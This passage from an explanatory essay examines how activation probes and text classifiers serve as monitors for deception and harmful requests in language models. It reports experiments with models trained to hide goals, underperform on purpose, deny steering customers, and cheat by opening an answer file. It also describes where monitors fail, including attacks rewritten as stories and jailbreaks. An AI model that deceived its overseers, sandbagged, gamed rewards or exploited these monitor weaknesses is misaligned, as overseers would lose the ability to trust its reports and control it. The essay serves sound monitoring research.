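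Particular words still affected the scores. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in serious cases, and the probe missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". The baselines in the main comparison were other language models, so the average AUROC doesn't show how well a word-count classifier could have done on the same tests. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o classes as high stakes.

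The form of the probe matters here as well. McKenzie and colleagues mostly used an attention probe, which gives each token t a score and a weight:

score = Σₜ αₜ(v·hₜ), where αₜ ∝ exp(q·hₜ)

The probe's vector v measures how high the stakes seem at each token, and q determines how much that token counts. In a message about a jammer for research purposes, v gave "jammer" a high score but q gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes. The probe itself combined the alarming object with the harmless context, so its success doesn't show that Llama had already combined them. However, simpler probes that averaged over the tokens did nearly as well.

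### Raising only the number

A stricter test of severity keeps the words almost the same and changes how bad the situation is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They first had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

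Anthropic then used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number. Tylenol is a common painkiller that can be fatal in large doses. Anthropic reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector measured just before the model's reply became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

In a second experiment, a cheerful user said that a dose of Tylenol had ended all their pain and asked for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference in emotion at the number itself. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was largest just before the reply. This is consistent with the model first processing the number and then combining it with the drug and the unit.

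Individual words don't easily explain this result. The two versions differ only in the number, and the user's tone is happy in both. The number 8,000 isn't alarming in itself, since walking 8,000 steps is harmless. A classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word could score 8,000 higher than 1,000, but it would then also rate walking 8,000 steps as more frightening than walking 1,000. The response also increased with the dose, which is harder to explain by a single trigger word.

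One alternative is that larger numbers simply increase fear. Situations where a smaller number is worse, such as hours of sleep before a long drive, can test this. Another is that the model has learned to associate large doses of Tylenol with texts about overdoses, which would require it to combine the drug and the number but not to represent danger in general. The model may also be preparing a worried reply, since the difference peaked just before it answered. Sofroniew and colleagues believe the difference in the user's message reflects the model's assessment of the situation. If so, preparing a reply can't be the whole explanation, but the processing at each token in the message could also help the model prepare for what comes next.

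To separate an actual danger from a mention of an overdose, a researcher could vary both the dose and what the user did with it:

h(8,000, took) − h(1,000, took) − h(8,000, threw away) + h(1,000, threw away)

In the factorial contrast, again, a response to the phrase "8,000 mg of Tylenol" would cancel because it would be the same whether the user took the tablets or threw them away. A response to the danger would be strong only when the user took the large dose. Repeating the test with unrelated dangers, such as driving speeds and voltages, would show whether the remaining difference points in the same direction each time.

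Some evidence suggests that one vector responds to different kinds of danger. The "afraid" vector also responded when a user reported a break-in while their phone was nearly dead, in a message that shares almost no words with the one about Tylenol. But fear and danger are different concepts. A person can fear a harmless spider, and the cheerful user isn't afraid of the overdose. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that steering with emotion vectors could change a model's preferences, but the dose experiments only measured activity, so they don't establish that the model uses this signal to judge severity.

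In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) recovered much of the same structure in Gemma 2 27B, although the relation to emotional intensity was less stable. When a text contained the name of a vector's emotion, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors aren't simple detectors of emotion words. But at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content, which makes it hard to infer what a vector represents from the text that activates it most.

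### Which possibility fits best

For harmful requests, the evidence favours *related directions* that share a common part. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Maruyama and Pace found a similar pattern in Olmo, where the directions for seven kinds of harm overlapped but were distinct. The direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the rest. A common part would explain why Schwarz's probes transferred to new topics and why CARE's shared direction worked fairly well on Gemma, though not on Qwen.

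The main reason for doubt is that the categories also differ in topic. A direction for financial crime will contain information about money whether or not the model has a special signal for financial harm, and some of the pattern in Olmo was present when its weights were random. *Ingredients only* therefore remains possible, but it has to explain more than it did for deception. The ingredients would have to distinguish requests on the same topic, and adding them would have to change both refusals and explicit judgements about harm.

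A researcher could also test whether a request's harmfulness and a situation's severity share a signal by adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction to the model's activations for the message about Tylenol. If they share one, the model should treat the overdose as more urgent and press the user to get medical help. If the direction represents only the harmfulness of requests, the model should become more likely to refuse to help the user get more tablets, but its estimate of how ill the user will become should not change.

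## What this means for monitors built on concept directions

A monitor flags some of a deployed model's inputs or outputs, for example so a person can review them. A probe that detects only a concept's ingredients can do this well if the model's traffic resembles the traffic on which the developer tested the probe.

To see why, suppose that deceptive responses usually have an incidental correlate, such as a tense tone. Let q be the share of deceptive responses with that tone, and m the share of honest responses with it. Then

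catch rate = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

false positive rate = m·f₁ + (1 − m)·f₀

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of deceptive responses that the monitor flags with and without the tone, and f₁ and f₀ are the same shares for honest responses. If none of these numbers changes between the test and deployment, neither result changes, whatever the probe detects. A company whose chatbot answers the same kinds of billing question every day may need nothing more.

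The monitor misses more deception when the usual ingredients, such as tension, accompany it less often. If the monitor catches 94% of tense deceptive responses (r₁) and 14% of the others (r₀), it catches 90% of all deceptive responses in a test where 95% of them are tense. If only half of the deceptive responses in deployment are tense, it catches 54%. It also raises false alarms when the ingredients appear without deception, as in a rehearsal or a game.

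A probe that accurately combined falsehood and intent would avoid both errors, even if the model had no deception signal of its own. A monitor therefore depends most on its score following the ingredients that define deception, rather than features that merely tend to occur with it. Whether the model represents deception itself becomes important when someone uses an alarm, or the lack of one, as evidence about what the model believes or wants.

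*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) calls these two uses a weak hope and a strong hope. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of several auditing tools, and it may respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, the detector supports confident claims about beliefs, for example that a model almost certainly doesn't think it has a particular goal.

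Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance on maths questions in English, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew about it. On models that had simply been told to lie, three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On the 13 trained models, the detectors' medians fell to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they knew. They conclude that today's detectors fall far short of the strong hope but might still satisfy the weak one.

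### A million responses

Even the weak hope requires a manageable number of false alarms. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged responses to find each deceptive one.

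Now suppose that 5% of the honest responses are innocent role-play, and that the monitor flags 40% of those. Role-play produces 19,998 false alarms and everything else produces 9,499, so precision falls to

90 / (90 + 29,497) ≈ 0.3%

A rate of 40% is mild compared with the earlier stress tests, in which two deception probes flagged at least 87% of innocent recitals.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need to test about 33,000 honest responses without a false alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for defences that stop 90% of attacks. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions, 47.4% of the interactions it stops are attacks. Whether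 that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers, since more false alarms are justified when the result is an extra phone call before a large bank transfer than when it is a blocked routine call.

A monitor's AUROC doesn't depend on how rare deception is, so it can't reveal this problem. A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of falsifying runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If the scores of honest and deceptive examples followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply a catch rate of about 71% at a 1% false positive rate. Part of the gap may come from setting the threshold on single turns but counting catches over whole runs. Even so, developers need to measure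 the catch rate at the threshold they intend to use.

### Probes for Gemini

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because defenders and attackers ask about the same things.

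Their training data included attack requests and innocent security questions, both labelled by experts, as well as artificial conversations and ordinary user traffic. The innocent questions resembled attack requests, for example by asking how a famous breach worked. All the training prompts were fairly short. The tests added prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, mostly code, along with known jailbreaks and attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

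The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text. The first averages a linear score over all tokens, and the second is an attention probe. The third, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Test | Linear average | Attention | Highest window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
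|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
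| Over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts mostly because it averages over all the tokens, not because of how the model represents concepts. An attack request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only 0.02% of the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but then any token can set off an alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging within short windows is a compromise between these two methods.

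The selected probe also made both errors we would expect if it detected a mix of ingredients rather than the concept itself. It flagged innocent security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, and it missed attacks about five times as often when they were rewritten as stories. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern when it read the text, so some of these prompts may be hard to judge. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that some labels are wrong.

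Each probe's threshold was set to minimise a weighted sum of errors. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These weights are a policy decision about who bears the burden of errors, and here more of it falls on security professionals than on other users.

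*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, including the reply as the model writes it. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate text classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

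That flag rate is very low, but the monitor's precision can still be low. The rate amounts to 500 alarms per million exchanges, so if 100 of the million were harmful, at most 20% of the alarms could be correct.

### Probes that watch agents

Deception is harder to monitor when a model works as an agent, because the model may take dozens of actions before anyone looks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this setting to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They deliberately did not target deceptive intent or misleading truths.

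The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half are honest and half are dishonest, and the set is controlled for length. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. In the main test, agents did ordinary computer tasks, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

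The test counted steps that an agent took before starting its side task as innocent, although the agent already had the secret instruction. These steps were a good near miss, because a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, which was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the text monitor did.

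Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data, whereas a developer has to choose one before deployment. How a threshold is set can greatly change the catch rate. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the code for the 2025 deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and coauthors, and correcting it reduced the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. The false positive rate in the sabotage test applies to each step, so if errors were independent, 39% of honest runs with 50 steps would contain at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

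Their probes did much better than earlier ones on models trained to hide a goal, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 for five of eight models. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having answered falsely worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight models shows that even an accurate lie detector can miss a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of these denials when the customer was an enterprise, but only 2% when the customer was on the free tier. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not "believe" it has the goal when serving them. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user could find nothing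 wrong, even if the probe classified every statement correctly.

### Five levels of monitoring

Developers can also use a concept direction during training, for example to make a model cheat less. Training against a probe can change what the probe measures. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies which detectors still work after such training, and distinguishes five levels of monitoring by how much of the original detector has to change.

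| Level | Detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer |
| 4 | A new probe on a different layer of the same model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

In one experiment, a model had to reach a target number by arithmetic without opening a file that contained the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. When Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the problems honestly.

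Whether the original probe still worked after training depended on how training used its score. The next table gives balanced accuracy for cheating and AUROC for the other two concepts. In "reward only", the score affected which responses training rewarded. In "direct", training could also adjust the activations to change the score. For sycophancy, training instead penalised the model when its preferences depended on the concept direction.

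| Concept and training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating, direct | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness, direct | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Level 2 was therefore enough for the language models, but an image classifier needed a higher level. After LEACE erased the pictures' background from a middle layer, the original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes also worked again within the next two layers, so levels 3 and 4 succeeded. In some other runs, training seemed to remove the background from the last layer, and even a new nonlinear probe failed there. A level 5 monitor could still examine the picture, but its success wouldn't show that the classifier represents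 the background.

A new probe's high score is less reassuring than it looks. For cheating, Fel and colleagues tested the probes by running the trained model on the original model's transcripts. The trained model itself hardly ever cheated, so we can't tell from this test whether the probe would catch the cheating that remained. The new probe may also rely on different ingredients from the old one, so it needs the same near-miss tests. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models.

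They also found that the harmfulness direction in one model rotated by about 50° during training, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor still works should therefore rerun its tests rather than rely on the angle between the old and new directions.

### Remedies and their costs

*Probes matched to a threat* suit a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends choosing a threat first, then training and testing a probe for it. The best matched probe raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657 on deliberate underperformance, but by only 0.001 where the general probe already scored 0.984. Even when the best probe for each dataset was picked afterwards, the average AUROC was 0.797, which is low for a monitor. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses followed bell curves of equal width, a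 probe with that AUROC would catch about 12% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%, up from about 5% for the general probe. Matched probes also leave other threats uncovered.

*Several probes combined* can cover more kinds of deception, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each independently flag 1% of honest responses, about 15% will trigger at least one probe. The developer then has to raise every threshold, so that each probe catches less deception, or train another classifier to combine the scores. Combining layers instead of kinds of deception has brought modest gains. In hallucination tests by Beaglehole and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best combination of layers beat the best single layer by one to five percentage points on three datasets and did about four points worse on the fourth.

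*Near-miss controls* reduce false alarms by addressing their cause. But they require people who can write and label difficult innocent examples, such as the security experts in the Gemini work, and they protect only against near misses that someone thought of. Data for unusual formats can also be expensive. Training an attention probe on very long prompts reduced its misses on them from 88% to 1.3%, but Kramár and colleagues report that it made training 22 times as expensive.

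*Periodic refitting* updates a probe to match a model as it changes. Each refit needs labelled examples, a new threshold and new tests. Refitting can't help if the new probe is the wrong kind, as with the linear probes on the image classifier.

*A second monitor that reads text* offers the largest gain in precision, provided that it makes different mistakes from the probe. In the earlier example of a million responses with 5% role-play, suppose the second monitor reads only the responses that the probe flagged and catches 90% of the deceptive ones among them. The table shows how the result depends on the second monitor's false positive rate.

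| Arrangement | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 29,497 | 0.3% |
| Probe that also flags only 1% of role-play | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Original probe, then a text monitor that flags 1% of the honest responses it reads | 81 | 295 | 22% |
| Original probe, then a text monitor that flags 40% of the role-play and 1% of the rest | 81 | 8,094 | 1.0% |
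| Improved probe, then a text monitor that flags 1% of the honest responses it reads | 81 | 100 | 45% |

If both monitors tend to flag role-play, the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and text classifiers seemed to use complementary information, and that combining them was more robust than using either alone. Adding a text monitor can take little computation, since the one in this example reads at most 3% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the total. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the estimates had wide uncertainty.

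Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was honest, so a text monitor that reads only the denial cannot tell them apart. Requiring a text monitor to confirm every probe alarm would therefore discard some of the cases where a probe is most useful. A developer could instead send the probe's highest-scoring cases straight to a person.

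### What to report before calling a probe a "deception monitor"

A developer who uses that name should publish enough for others to work out what an alarm means:

- The definition of deception, with examples of what it excludes. If the probe detects only knowing falsehoods, "falsehood monitor" is a better name.
- The intended traffic, including languages, lengths and formats, and whether the model chats or acts as an agent.
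- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and whether the false positive rate is per token, step, response or conversation.
- The catch rate at that threshold for each kind of deception, including misleading truths and lies that the model tells without an instruction.
- The false positive rate on real harmless traffic, and separately on role-play, fiction, sarcasm, honest mistakes and truthful answers about alarming subjects. An overall average can hide a rate of 40% in one of these groups.
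- Precision over a range of plausible base rates, with the uncertainty. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends this because developers rarely know the true rate, and advises separate figures where it differs between kinds of request.
- The scores of simpler alternatives on the same tests, such as a word-count classifier, a text monitor and the model's own answer to a direct question.
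- The date of the last test, whether training has used the probe since then, and which of the five levels of monitoring still works.
- What happens after an alarm, and how many alarms the reviewers can handle.

None of these items requires proof that the model has a deception signal. A developer who claims that the monitor detects the model's representation of deception should also report what remains of the direction after accounting for falsehood and intent, whether the direction is similar across unrelated topics, and whether removing or adding it changes several behaviours that depend on deception. Without those results, it would be more accurate to name the monitor after what the tests covered, such as "a probe that flags false statements in customer-service chats".
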